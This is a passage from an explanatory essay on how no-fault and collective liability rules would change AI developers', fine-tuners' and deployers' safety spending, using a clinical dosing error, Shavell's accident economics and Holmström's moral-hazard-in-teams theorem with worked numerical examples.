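# Does no-fault collective liability raise or lower safety effort across AI supply chains?

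## What no-fault collective liability is

Under no-fault collective liability, a group of firms shares the cost of harm from an accident, whether or not any of them was careless. The United States already has versions of it for vaccine injuries, reactor accidents and polluted land. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) proposes all three as possible models for artificial intelligence, where several firms usually contribute to one product and a court may struggle to determine each firm's part in a failure. Such a rule could raise or lower those firms' safety effort, meaning the money, staff and computing they spend, or the delay they accept, to make harm less likely or less severe. It gives firms a reason to look for precautions that no court would have demanded, because they pay even when blameless, but also a reason to take less care, because they pay only part of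 the bill for their own mistakes.

### One wrong dose, three firms

A doctor might consult a clinical assistant, a program built on a general-purpose language model, about a blood thinner for a hospital patient with badly failing kidneys. Suppose it recommended the standard dose of enoxaparin. Healthy kidneys clear that drug from the body, but this patient's would not, and the patient would bleed. This kind of mistake is a real risk. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RxEval*, a test of AI prescribing built from hospital records, that heparin and enoxaparin share a code in a standard drug classification, although only heparin is safe in severe kidney impairment.

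Three firms stood between the model and the patient. A developer trained the general model, a fine-tuner adapted it to clinical work, and a deployer, here the hospital, put it in front of doctors. (Names for these roles vary. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call the adapting firm the deployer and the hospital the user.)

The developer could have trained the model to ask about kidney function before naming a dose, tested it on dosing before release, and warned its customers about the failures it found. In the economic model in Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), safety training by the developer benefits every firm downstream, while training by a downstream firm benefits only that firm. But Reed and colleagues write that developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use them, while customers know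 the use but may not know the limitations. They add that some risks appear only when the parts are combined.

More medical training may do little here, though it is the fine-tuner's obvious remedy. Chen and colleagues found that medical fine-tuning raised a model's score by at most 2.2 points out of 100, on a measure that penalises both missed drugs and wrongly chosen ones. The best of their 16 models picked exactly the right set of drugs, doses and routes in 46.1% of questions. A separate program that checks each recommended dose looks more promising. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Doximity, a clinical AI company, released research in October 2026 in which its own dose-verification tool beat general-purpose models. Doximity has an obvious interest in that result, but a fine-tuner can add this kind of safeguard, while a developer,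 who does not know the product, probably cannot.

The hospital could have connected the assistant to its laboratory records, kept it away from high-risk drugs, or had a pharmacist review each order. Leaving a doctor in charge is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of an AI assistant in sixteen Kenyan clinics, where harmful recommendations appeared in 7.8% of encounters, most often about medication. Clinicians followed the harmful advice, fully or in part, in 59% of those cases, though a follow-up review confirmed no patient injuries. In an issue brief reported in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the American Medical Association gives developers, health organisations and physicians distinct responsibilities, and argues that physicians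 cannot be the last barrier against faults outside their control.

So each firm could have done something to prevent the harm, but it may still be impossible to prove that any of them was careless. In a similar case, Hilbert traces a health chatbot's dangerous misinformation to the choice of what the model optimises, its tendency to invent facts and the decision to use it in medicine. No single parameter or setting accounts for the error. If compensation depends on proof of carelessness, the patient could receive nothing.

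### When payment is due, and who pays

"No-fault" concerns whether victims must prove carelessness. Under fault-based liability, or negligence, a firm pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. Under strict liability, it pays for harm it caused even if it was careful. Negligence is the dominant rule, as Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of the subject, and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives. A no-fault scheme also pays victims without proof of carelessness, but usually from a fund and often in place of a lawsuit. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel 2025) calls ordinary lawsuits the stick, immunity for firms that accept audits and disclosure the carrot, and no-fault schemes the net.

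"Collective" refers to who pays. Suppose the patient's loss is $900,000 and the three firms' shares are equal. Under proportionate liability, each firm owes the patient $300,000, and if the fine-tuner has gone bankrupt, the patient goes $300,000 short. Under joint and several liability, the patient may collect all $900,000 from the hospital, which then has to pursue the other two firms for their shares and absorbs whatever the fine-tuner cannot pay. Under a pool, the patient is
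paid from a fund financed by many hospitals and software firms, most of which had no involvement with this patient.

Liability can be collective without being no-fault, or the reverse. Careless firms that together cause one indivisible injury have long been jointly liable, which is collective liability based on fault. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) describes a Rhode Island bill, which Weil helped design, that would make only the developer liable for certain wrongful acts of an AI system. It would apply when neither the user nor any firm that had modified the system intended or could have foreseen those acts, and the victim would not have to show that the developer was careless. The table gives a familiar example of each combination that has one.

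| | One payer | Proportionate shares | Joint and several | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fault-based** | A careless driver sued by a pedestrian | Negligence suits in US states that divide damages by degree of fault | The traditional common-law rule for an indivisible injury | The UK Motor Insurers' Bureau, which pays for accidents caused by uninsured drivers |
| **Strict** | A firm that uses explosives | Superfund, the US law on toxic-waste sites, if a polluter proves its part of the damage separable | Superfund in other cases | The US nuclear operators' shared cover for reactor accidents |
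| **No-fault scheme** | An employer that pays its own workers' compensation claims | none | none | The US vaccine injury fund; New Zealand's accident scheme |

No-fault collective liability covers every cell in the lower two rows except those in the first column. A firm's reasons to be careful differ a good deal among these cells.

### Lawsuits and levies

Even two schemes in the same cell that both pay victims from a pool can have opposite effects on safety, depending on whether victims keep the right to sue and how the fund sets its contributions.

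If victims can still sue, a careless firm risks the same court judgment as before, minus whatever the fund has already paid. If the law bars lawsuits, the firm's contribution to the fund is the only payment for harm it still faces, so its incentive to take care depends on the contribution's size and structure (reputation and regulators aside). Hilbert wants pools to complement fault-based liability, not replace it.

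Contributions may be a flat levy, which ignores the payer's own safety and accident record, or a risk-rated levy, which rises with the payer's measured risk or past claims. Basing the levy on past claims is called experience rating. Private insurers have long faced the same choice. In a later, shorter survey also called *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2008) shows that full insurance does not reduce safety if the insurer can observe how careful its customer is, because the premium then falls as care improves. If the insurer cannot observe this, full cover encourages moral hazard, meaning that the customer takes less care because someone else bears the cost. Insurers respond by covering only part of the loss. The manager of an AI fund would face the same problem, with the added difficulty of judging from the outside how much care went into a model.

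The main appeal of flat levies and a bar on lawsuits is that they cost little to run. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim. He concludes that if no one needed an incentive to reduce risk, it would be best to drop liability and compensate people through insurance. The case for lawsuits, and the main objection to replacing them, must therefore rest largely on how lawsuits affect safety.

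### The stake

The economics of accidents has an exact statement of how much safety effort is enough. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises though by less and less, and *h* the harm if one happens. The total cost to society is

*x + p(x)h*

and the efficient level of care, *x\**, is the one that makes this sum smallest. It lies where one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm, or −*p′(x\*)h* = 1. A firm that pays the full *h* after every accident has the same sum as its own bill, so it chooses *x\** without being told to. This is the result in Shavell that matters most here: a firm takes efficient care when it bears the whole extra harm that its carelessness causes.

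A firm's *stake*, *s*, is the share of each extra dollar of harm that it expects to pay itself. The firm chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimise *x + s·p(x)h*, so it stops where −*p′(x)h* = 1/*s*. With a stake of one, this is the efficient level of care, but with a stake of one half, the firm stops when another dollar of care would still prevent two dollars of expected harm.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the hospital has a 5% risk each year of one dosing accident that costs $900,000, for an expected harm of $45,000. Paying a pharmacist $12,000 to check orders cuts the risk to 2% and the expected harm to $18,000. The check is worth buying because it prevents $27,000 of expected harm. A second check, for another $15,000, would cut the risk to 1% and prevent only $9,000 more, so efficient care is one check. A hospital that pays for all its accidents buys only the first check.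 If its stake is one third, it would save $9,000 by spending $12,000, so it buys neither. The first check saves the hospital money only if its stake is above about 44%.

When firms split damages equal to the harm done, their shares add up to 100%, so they cannot each bear the full cost of the harm. Economists know this problem from the theory of teams. Under any liability rule, a firm that cannot afford the damages it owes bears a smaller share than the law intends.

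Under fault-based liability, a hospital pays for an accident only if its care fell below the court's standard. If that standard is one check, the hospital buys the check to avoid paying all the damages. In theory this gives the same care as strict liability, but it requires much more of the court. Shavell notes that under strict liability the court needs to observe only the harm, while under negligence it must also work out the efficient level of care and observe the actual level. The standard cannot cover any part of care that the court cannot observe, so the firm has no reason to get that part right. Much of what a developer does to make a model safe is probably unobservable to a court.

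### Care and activity

A firm decides both how carefully to do something and how much of it to do. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, illustrated these two decisions with drivers and pedestrians. A driver who must pay for every accident considers both how carefully to drive and whether the trip is worth its risk, but one who pays only when careless has no reason to consider the second question.

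The full cost of the hospital's using the assistant with one check is $30,000 a year, including $12,000 for the pharmacist and $18,000 in remaining expected harm. Under strict liability, the hospital pays all of that, so it uses the assistant only if the benefit exceeds $30,000. Under a fault-based rule, a careful hospital pays only the $12,000 and its patients bear the rest. A hospital that gains $20,000 from the assistant will therefore use it, at a net loss to society of $10,000. In general, a firm under a fault-based rule expands until the benefit of one more unit of activity equals *x\**, when it should stop at *x\* + p(x\*)h*. The gap is widest where expected harm remains high even after every reasonable precaution.

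For a developer, activity means how many models it releases, how soon, and how much it lets them do on their own. Weil expects negligence suits to miss most of this. Courts ask whether an SUV driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to others or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects them to ask whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it was reasonable to build that kind of system at all. Shavell also lists research and development among the activities that a negligence standard is hard to apply to.

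A levy can also separate the two decisions. A fixed charge on each use of the assistant reduces use by making it more expensive, but it gives the hospital no reason to hire the pharmacist.

### Higher or lower than what?

The hospital's case also shows that whether no-fault collective liability raises or lowers safety effort depends on the rule it replaces. The figures below are what the hospital itself saves each year from the pharmacist's check, which is also the most it would pay for one. The check prevents $27,000 of harm under each rule.

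| Rule | Hospital's own saving from the check |
|---|---|
| No liability | $0 |
| Fault-based; victims manage to prove one careless accident in ten | $4,500 |
| Fault-based; a careless hospital always pays | $45,000 |
| Strict; the hospital pays alone | $27,000 |
| Strict; three firms pay equal thirds | $9,000 |
| Pool of 1,000 firms; equal levies, no lawsuits | $27 |
| Pool; levies fully experience-rated, no lawsuits | $27,000 |

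Replacing the weak fault-based rule with equal thirds doubles the hospital's saving, which is enough for it to buy a check that costs $6,000. Replacing strict liability on the hospital alone with equal thirds cuts the saving by two thirds, and the hospital no longer buys the $12,000 check. People who agree on every step of the theory can therefore disagree about the reform because they disagree about how often AI victims will prove fault. The two pools at the bottom are both no-fault and collective, but they differ from each other more than most of the rules above them do.

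The hospital saves $45,000 by having the check because it escapes liability even for accidents the check does not prevent. If the court charged it only for accidents the check would have stopped, it would save $27,000, which is what the check is worth to patients. This gap makes mistakes by courts expensive. Suppose the check cost $40,000 and a court wrongly insisted on it. The hospital would comply. Under strict liability it would drop the check, and although expected harm would rise by $27,000 a year, society would be $13,000 better off. Shavell reports that, in general, firms unsure where the court will draw the line may take too much care to avoid being found negligent by mistake.

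Safety spending can thus change without a matching change in harm, so a study that measures one has not measured the other. Harm also depends on how much people use AI. In Tsoy's model, which covers everyday errors and not catastrophes, a legal minimum level of safety raises firms' investment in safety, but a strict minimum also cuts their profits and may slow the adoption of AI or drive the developer from the market. Harm would then fall partly because people used the product less. A rise or fall in claims is also a poor measure of harm, because a scheme that makes claiming easier will record more injuries even if no more people are hurt.

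## Why sharing the cost weakens each firm's effort

Splitting the bill into equal thirds cut the hospital's saving from a pharmacist's check from $27,000 to $9,000. The economist Bengt Holmström proved that, under certain conditions, no split gives every firm a reason to take efficient care. This holds even if a legislature gives some firms larger shares, lets the shares change as harm grows, or raises everyone's bill sharply once losses pass a threshold. His article, *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), was about how to divide the proceeds when several people produce something together and nobody can see how hard each of them worked. Harm from an AI product poses the same problem, except that the firms divide a bill instead of proceeds.

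### What Holmström assumed

Put in terms of harm, the theorem needs five conditions:

- Nobody outside a firm can see how much care it took, so its payment cannot depend on its care.
- Everyone can see the total harm, but that is a single number, and it does not reveal whose lapse was responsible.
- The firms' payments add up to exactly the harm done. This is budget balance.
- Care works smoothly: each extra dollar prevents a little harm, and slightly less than the dollar before it.
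- The firms choose their care once, separately, each taking the others' care as given.

Border (2004) makes a further condition explicit in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of notes that fills gaps in Holmström's proof. Each party must value an extra dollar equally whether it is rich or poor, which makes it indifferent to risk itself.

The first condition, which rules out fault-based liability, fits AI developers fairly well for the reasons already given. The last condition fits less well because firms in a supply chain sign contracts and deal with each other for years.

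### Why the shares cannot all be whole

Let *xᵢ* be what firm *i* spends on care, *H* the harm that results from all the firms' spending together, and *tᵢ(H)* what firm *i* pays when the harm is *H*. With *n* firms, budget balance means that

*t₁(H) + t₂(H) + … + tₙ(H) = H*

for every possible *H*. As with a single firm, care is efficient where one more dollar from any of them prevents exactly one dollar of harm:

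−∂*H*/∂*xᵢ* = 1

Each firm, however, minimises its own bill, *xᵢ + tᵢ(H)*, and therefore stops where

*tᵢ′(H)* × (−∂*H*/∂*xᵢ*) = 1

The term *tᵢ′(H)* is the firm's stake. Both conditions hold only if every firm's stake is one. But if the payments always add up to the harm, one extra dollar of harm must raise them by one dollar in total. The stakes therefore also add up to one, so two or more firms cannot each have a stake of one. Any firm with a smaller stake stops adding effort too early, at the point where its share of the harm avoided by a little more effort equals the cost of that effort.

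Border labels this argument a "fake proof" because it works only for payments that change smoothly with harm. A legislature could write a rule under which payments jump, such as a heavy surcharge once harm exceeds the efficient level. The full proof covers those rules too. Suppose three firms are taking efficient care and one cuts back until harm rises by $1m. Near the efficient level, a dollar of care prevents about a dollar of harm, so the firm saves nearly $1m. To deter it, the rule must raise its payment by at least that much. But nobody knows which of the three cut back, so the rule must raise each firm's payment by nearly $1m, for a total of nearly $3m. Since there is only $1m of extra harm to charge for, at least one firm gains by cutting back, whether payments change smoothly or jump.

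Some of the conditions matter less than they seem to. When care is all-or-nothing, like the pharmacist's check, splitting liability equally three ways deters a worthwhile precaution only if the losses it prevents are less than three times its cost.

Harm can also be measured in several parts. Battaglini's *Joint Production in Teams* shows that a budget-balanced rule can generally produce efficient care if observers can measure enough separate parts of the result. The number of measures must exceed the firms' total number of separate decisions about care, divided by *n* − 1. Three firms that each make one decision need two measures, while three firms that each make four decisions need seven. With enough measures, any one firm's lapse leaves a pattern that at least one other firm could not have caused. If a lapse by the developer raises dosing errors and privacy breaches in different proportions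 from a lapse by the hospital, the pattern rules out at least one firm, which can then receive the surcharge that the others pay. However, chance makes these patterns harder to distinguish, and a developer makes far more than four decisions about safety, so many more measures would be needed.

### Three firms, three accidents

Suppose a developer, a fine-tuner and a deployer would together cause three accidents a year, each costing $300m, if none of them spent money on safety. A firm that spends *x* million dollars a year on safety cuts the expected annual harm by 20√*x* million dollars. Its first million prevents $20m of harm, and its hundredth prevents about $1m. Assume also that one firm's spending doesn't change how much harm another's prevents.

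For a firm with stake *s*, the next dollar of care saves 10*s*/√*x* dollars. It stops when that equals one dollar, which gives

*x* = 100*s*²

A firm with half a stake therefore spends a quarter as much as one with a full stake. The table compares several rules. In the pool, 300 such firms in 100 supply chains pay equal levies that together cover all the harm.

| Rule | Each firm's stake | Each firm's spending | Harm per supply chain | Harm plus spending |
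|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0 | $0 | $900m | $900m |
| Flat pool of 300 firms | 1/300 | about $1,100 | $898m | $898m |
| One firm pays for everything | 1 for that firm, 0 for the others | $100m by that firm, $0 by the others | $700m | $800m |
| Equal thirds | 1/3 | $11.1m | $700m | $733m |
| Full stakes for all | 1 | $100m | $300m | $600m |

Compared with making each firm bear the full loss, splitting it equally among three firms cuts each firm's safety spending by almost nine tenths and more than doubles the harm. The flat pool almost eliminates safety effort, because a firm that prevented $1m of harm would lower its own levy by only about $3,300.

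However, ordinary strict liability does not make every firm bear the full loss, because victims collect their losses only once. If the law had previously made one firm liable for the whole loss, splitting liability equally among three firms would cut total safety spending from $100m to $33m and leave harm unchanged. Three firms making only their cheapest improvements would prevent as much harm as one firm making both cheap and expensive ones. Harm stays exactly the same here because of the square-root formula, and with other formulas it could rise or fall.

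### Charging every firm for all of it

A legislature controls budget balance more directly than Holmström's other conditions. Under whole-harm liability, each firm pays for the full harm, so every firm's stake is one. In the example, each firm then spends $100m, harm falls to $300m, and each pays $300m in damages. The state collects $900m, gives the victims $300m and has $600m left. If it returns $200m to each firm, the firms together pay what the victims lost.

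The refund must be a fixed sum. If the state instead returned two thirds of whatever it collected, each firm's refund would grow with the harm, and the firm would again bear only one third of any additional harm. When each firm pays full damages and receives a fixed refund, it bears $200m a year, made up of $100m for care and $100m in net damages. All three firms are therefore better off than under equal thirds, where each bears $244m.

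Economists worked this out mainly for pollution. A regulator can measure the fertiliser in a lake but often cannot tell which farm it came from. *Group Incentives for Environmental Protection and Natural Resource Management* (Segerson 2022), a review of that literature, shows that every farmer has a reason to take efficient care if each is taxed on the entire lake's pollution, at a rate equal to the damage from one more unit. If the farms' contributions add up, each farmer's best choice is also the same whatever the neighbours do.

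Cooter and Porat (2005), in *Total Liability for Excessive Harm*, brought the idea into liability law and extended it to supply chains. In one example, a company makes bottles and another fills them with soda. Some bottles explode, and nobody can tell whether the glass or the filling was at fault. If each company pays for all the explosions above the rate expected from best practice, each has a full incentive to prevent them. They apply the same reasoning to two hospitals, one that diagnoses melanoma and another that treats it, where 20% of patients die but only 15% would under best practice. They acknowledge that a hospital might respond by turning away the patients least likely to survive.

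The proposal closest to current technology concerns self-driving cars. *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell, 2019) considers a collision that causes each of two owners a $25,000 loss. Under ordinary strict liability, each pays the other's damages, so each ends up $25,000 worse off, the same as with no liability, even though the accident cost $50,000. Strict liability for manufacturers does not help, because buyers cover it through the cost of the car and still receive compensation for their own losses. Shavell proposes paying damages to the state instead. Each owner would then bear their own $25,000 loss and pay $25,000 in damages, which together equal the full cost of the accident.

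In one of Shavell's examples, a car buyer can spend $1,000 on extra safety that saves the owner $625 in expected losses and saves other people the same amount. The extra safety is worth buying because it saves $1,250 in total, but an owner who bears only half the cost of accidents does not buy it. Under the reform, crash victims get nothing from whoever hit them. Shavell relies on people's own insurance to compensate them, because it costs less than going through the courts. In an AI supply chain, the injured patient is usually outside the chain, so the state could pay the patient and still charge each firm the full cost of the harm.

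A cruder way to break the budget is to fine every firm a fixed amount whenever harm exceeds the efficient level. In the example, any fine between $100m and $900m makes it worthwhile for each firm to spend $100m if it expects the other two to do the same. But if it expects them to spend nothing, it would have to spend $900m to meet the target alone, so it spends nothing too. It is therefore stable for all three firms to spend $100m, but also for all three to spend nothing.

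Segerson reports that in laboratory experiments, mostly with students, group penalties generally worked as the theory predicts, and taxes proportional to total pollution tended to do better than fixed penalties. Some members still did less than their part even when the group met its target. The students were playing for small sums in a game with known rules, which is very different from a company deciding how to train a model.

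Real cases are scarce and usually fit the theory only partly. Cooter and Porat describe a tax on farmers whose phosphorus runs into the Florida Everglades. It was to start at $24.89 an acre and rise in steps to $35 unless the whole basin cut its phosphorus by more than 25%, so each farmer's tax depended on everyone's pollution. But the tax was based on acreage, not directly on the damage, so it did not necessarily give any farmer a full stake in reducing that damage.

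### Firms that leave

Without the refund, whole-harm liability can drive firms out of business even when society gains from keeping them. Suppose each of the three firms earns $250m a year before safety costs and damages. Together they earn $750m and impose costs of $600m, so society gains from their staying in business. But each would have to pay $400m without the refund and would shut down, whereas the refund lowers the payment to $200m, which each firm can afford.

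Cooter and Porat treat this as the decisive objection to charging every participant for all the harm. In their example of five factories that each cause harm of 100, every factory pays 500 and would need a subsidy of 400 to bring its net payment down to the harm it caused. Charging every participant in full also encourages mergers. Without a refund, a developer, fine-tuner and deployer that merged would owe $300m a year instead of $900m, even if the merger made no business sense.

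A refund solves the problem in theory, but it requires the state to know the efficient level of harm in advance and to decide who counts as a participant. An AI product may also depend on a cloud provider, several data suppliers and a maker of monitoring software. If the state adds any of them to the group, it must issue another full bill and recalculate everyone's refund. The state's payments and receipts also match only on average. In a year with no accidents, it pays the firms $600m and collects nothing. After an accident, a small fine-tuner may not have $300m to pay its bill.

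Cooter and Porat prefer to charge each firm only for the harm above an efficient target, which is $300m in the three-firm example. Any firm that cuts its care pushes harm above the target and pays for the whole excess, so its stake is one. If all firms take efficient care, nobody pays and no refund is needed. Victims or the state then bear the remaining harm, and slightly too many firms enter the market. Cooter and Porat would correct that with a fixed tax on participation.

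That version works if harm depends only on care, but accidents also depend on luck. A firm that pays only in bad years gains nothing from preventing the first accident of the year. If accidents arrive independently, each firm's stake in the example falls to about 77%, its spending falls to $59m, and expected harm is about $439m. Cooter and Porat argue that random errors in measuring harm don't affect care if they average out to zero. That would be true if firms also received a credit when harm fell below the target, but their rule gives no credit. Segerson notes that where firms pay only above a baseline, uncertainty changes the rate the state should charge. In this example, the rate would have to exceed 100%.

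Setting the target is also difficult. Cooter and Porat suggest starting with a lenient target and tightening it each year until firms begin to pay rather than improve. They add that the state must keep tightening it as technology makes prevention cheaper. That seems workable for water pollution, but the capabilities and uses of AI products change within months, so the right target could easily change faster than the state can find it.

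### Firms that act as one

Each result so far assumes that the firms choose their levels of care separately. If they can observe one another's care and make binding agreements about it, the ranking of the rules changes.

*The Structure of Penalties in Environmental Enforcement* (Segerson and Tietenberg, 1992) analyses the simplest case, a company and its environmental manager. The damage from an accident depends on the manager's care and the company's scale of production. If the company can tie the manager's pay to care, and the manager can demand more pay from a company that runs larger risks, fining either one for the damage is enough. Whichever one is fined will pass the cost on to the other in a way that corrects the other's behaviour. Fining both in full then produces too much precaution.

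If pay can't be tied to either party's behaviour, both need to face a full fine, but if it can be tied to one party's behaviour, the fine should fall on the other party. AI firms can similarly use prices, warranties and promises to cover each other's damages. How well these work depends on what each firm can find out about its partners.

The three-firm example shows how much this matters. In the table, "joint decisions" means that the firms choose all three levels of care to minimise their combined cost. The last rule does not account for luck.

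| Rule | Separate decisions | Joint decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | $11.1m of care each; total cost $733m | $100m each; total cost $600m |
| Whole harm | $100m each; total cost $600m | $225m each; total cost $675m |
| Harm above the target only | $100m each; total cost $600m | $100m each; total cost $600m |

Under equal thirds, three cooperating firms together pay for all the harm, so they take the right level of care. Under whole-harm liability, each firm pays for all the harm, so together they pay three dollars for each dollar of it. They therefore spend until no accidents remain, which costs society $75m more than the right level of care would. They would also keep collecting $600m a year in refunds. Segerson reports that in laboratory experiments, letting members talk made cooperation more likely, but under some schemes it also led them to cut pollution more than was efficient.

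The three firms would spend too much on safety, paying an extra $375m a year to prevent the last $300m of harm. In practice, they might find it cheaper to withdraw useful products than to perfect them. Under Holmström's theorem, splitting liability into equal thirds fails only if the firms cannot observe and discipline one another, and if they can, whole-harm liability fails instead. A legislature therefore has to know how much the firms can see of each other's work before it can tell which rule needs fixing.

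### Accidents that nobody reports

If firms can cooperate to prevent accidents, they can also cooperate to conceal them. Under whole-harm liability, each of the three firms pays for the full harm, so a $300m accident costs them $900m in total. They could offer the victims $400m to keep the accident from the authorities, and both the firms and the victims would be better off. Under ordinary liability, the firms have no comparable surplus to share, because the victims receive everything the firms pay.

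Shavell considers the incentive to hide accidents a serious problem for his own proposal. If two car owners lose $30,000 and $20,000 in a collision, hiding it saves them $50,000 in payments to the state. He thinks the rule suits self-driving cars because they record their movements electronically and the state can require those systems to report accidents. He is unsure the rule would be worth having for most other accidents. AI products often keep logs too, but a clinical assistant's log can contain its recommendation of the standard dose without any record that the patient bled as a result.

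Punitive damages in American law are a close parallel. Courts award them to punish a defendant, in addition to compensating the victim's loss, and some US states take a share. *Found Money?* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2003) models the effect and finds that both sides act to avoid the state's share. They become less likely to go to trial, and they settle for lower amounts. Oregon can go to court to protect its share, but a 2010 decision in *Patton v. Target* allowed the parties to settle without the state's consent after the jury's verdict but before judgment (OregonLaws, *Distribution of punitive damages*). A scheme that charged AI firms three times the victims' loss would give them a stronger reason to settle in the same way.

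### Whoever keeps the surplus

The party that collects more than the victims lost benefits from more losses. In the example, each extra $300m accident brings in $900m, of which the collector pays $300m in compensation. It keeps the other $600m because the refunds are fixed.

The collector could act on that interest cheaply. Suppose again that one firm cuts its care until harm rises by $1m. The firm saves $997,500 on care but pays $1m more in damages, so it loses $2,500, while the collector gains $2m. A dishonest collector could pay the firm $10,000 to be slightly careless, and both would profit.

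Schemes that collect more than the harm, or pay out less than the team produced, should save the cost of supervision, yet organisations mostly supervise. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, argue that this is because the third party who keeps the difference creates a moral hazard of its own. Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, identifies when the third party could cheat and designs a payment scheme that removes the incentive to do so.

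A government department is less likely than a private claimant to bribe a company into causing accidents. It would probably show its bias in milder ways, such as overestimating harm or setting the target too low. It might also be reluctant to support safety rules that would reduce its revenue. Much depends on who receives the money. For groups that set up such a scheme by contract, Cooter and Porat suggest sending the payments to an outsider such as a charity. A charity would also benefit from the payments, but a cancer charity has no influence over how a language model is trained, while a safety regulator funded by the surplus would have a great deal.

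### Punishing all but one

*Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that budget balance and efficient care are compatible if the firms dislike risk enough. Under Rasmusen's "massacre" contract, when the team falls short, every member except one, chosen at random, pays a penalty, and the spared member receives everything the others lose.

For the three firms, this might mean that each pays $100m if harm stays at $300m. If harm is higher, a lottery would pick two firms to pay an extra $1bn each, and the third would receive their $2bn, less the additional harm. Total payments would still equal the harm. A firm that cares only about averages is hardly deterred, because a two-thirds chance of losing $1bn and a one-third chance of gaining $2bn cancel out. A firm that hates risk would spend a lot to avoid the lottery, and if it spends $100m on care, the lottery never happens.

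This is consistent with Holmström's theorem, which assumes that nobody minds risk. Rasmusen proves that, at least when the members are alike, the massacre contract works whenever some other budget-balanced contract would. It works better than the "scapegoat" contract, which punishes one member and rewards the rest, because it exposes each member to the greatest possible risk. Both contracts work only if members strongly dislike risk or have a lot of money to lose.

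This seems unlikely to work for AI firms. Before the lottery, all of them would prefer to cancel it and share the bill normally, so the draw has to be automatic. More seriously, Rasmusen assumes that the result depends on effort alone, but real accidents also depend on luck. If careful firms still cause one accident a year on average, and accidents arrive independently, about one year in four will bring two or more. The lottery would then take $1bn at a time from careful firms at random. Large firms with many shareholders also tend to be the least risk-averse, while a small, risk-averse fine-tuner could never pay.

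## How the firms' safety work fits together

In the three-firm example, a dollar that the deployer spends on safety prevents the same amount of harm whatever the developer and the fine-tuner do. In practice, the firms' safety efforts interact. One firm's filter can make another's redundant, and one firm's careless update can waste what the others spent on safety. These interactions can reverse the ranking of liability rules by how much safety they produce.

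### Substitutes, complements and weakest links

Two firms' safety efforts are *substitutes* if, when one firm does more, an extra dollar spent by the other prevents less harm. For example, if the fine-tuner added a program that catches nine in ten wrong doses, training the developer's model to ask about kidney function would prevent only about a tenth as many accidents as it would without the program.

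Safety work is *complementary* if more work by one firm raises the value of an extra dollar spent by the other. For example, if the developer tests its model on cases of kidney failure and tells the hospital where the model makes mistakes, the hospital's pharmacist knows which orders to read closely. The harm that firm *i*'s next dollar prevents is −∂*H*/∂*xᵢ*. As *xⱼ* rises, this quantity rises if the firms' work is complementary and falls if it is substitutable.

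Safety efforts are extreme complements in the *weakest link* case, where harm depends only on the firm that spends least on safety. Theft of medical records comes close to this. If all three firms hold copies of the same records, a thief needs only the worst-protected copy, so better security at the other two firms doesn't help.

Fine-tuning can create a similar dependence. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning a model for performance can degrade its safety, especially when anyone can download the model's weights. A developer might spend heavily on teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a fine-tuner might then train it on clinical notes without retesting the refusals. The developer's spending then prevents harm only to the extent that the refusals survive fine-tuning.

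### Equal thirds with a weakest link

Suppose harm starts at $900m a year, as before, but now falls by 60√*m* million dollars, where *m* is the lowest of the three firms' spending in millions. In the efficient outcome, each firm still spends $100m and harm is still $300m. At that level, one more dollar from every firm would cost $3 and prevent $3 of harm.

Under equal thirds, a firm that spends $1 less than its partners at this point saves $1 but raises harm by $3 and pays $1 of it, so it gains nothing. Spending $1 more than they do prevents no further harm. Each firm therefore does best by matching the others, and the same is true at every lower level, so any common level of spending from zero to $100m is stable.

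Holmström's theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that each firm's extra dollar always prevents a little harm. Legros and Matthews (1993), in *Efficient and Nearly-Efficient Partnerships*, identified exactly when partners who divide everything among themselves can still reach full efficiency. Weakest-link partnerships, which economists call Leontief, meet their condition, and so do most partnerships in which each member has a limited number of options. They also showed that many partnerships in which effort varies continuously can get very close to efficiency. However, this requires partners to choose their effort partly at random, under penalties that grow as the result approaches full efficiency, which seems impractical for a company's safety department.

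The remaining problem is coordination. All three firms prefer the efficient outcome, which costs each of them $200m in care and damages, to all spending nothing, which costs each $300m. But suppose a firm expects each partner to spend either $100m or nothing. If it spends $100m and either partner spends nothing, it bears $400m in total. It will therefore spend only if it thinks there is a better than even chance that both partners will too. If the partners decide independently, it must be about 71% sure that each will spend.

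Unequal shares make the problem worse, because lowering the smallest firm's share of liability can reduce even the largest firm's safety spending. The highest common level of spending the firms can sustain is 900*s*² million dollars, where *s* is the smallest share. If the law assigns a small fine-tuner only a tenth of the liability, the fine-tuner will spend at most $9m, and its partners have no reason to spend more. Harm is then at least $720m.

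The table compares this case with the original example and with perfect substitutes, where harm depends only on the three firms' total spending. With perfect substitutes, harm falls by about 34.6 times the square root of that total, so the efficient outcome is again $300m of total spending and $300m of harm. The firms choose their spending separately in every case.

| Rule | Harm with substitutes | Harm with independent work | Harm with a weakest link |
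|---|---|---|---|
| One firm pays for everything | $300m | $700m | $900m |
| Equal thirds | $700m | $700m | $300m to $900m |
| Flat pool of 300 firms | $898m | $898m | $894m to $900m |
| Each firm pays the whole harm | $300m | $300m | $0 to $900m |

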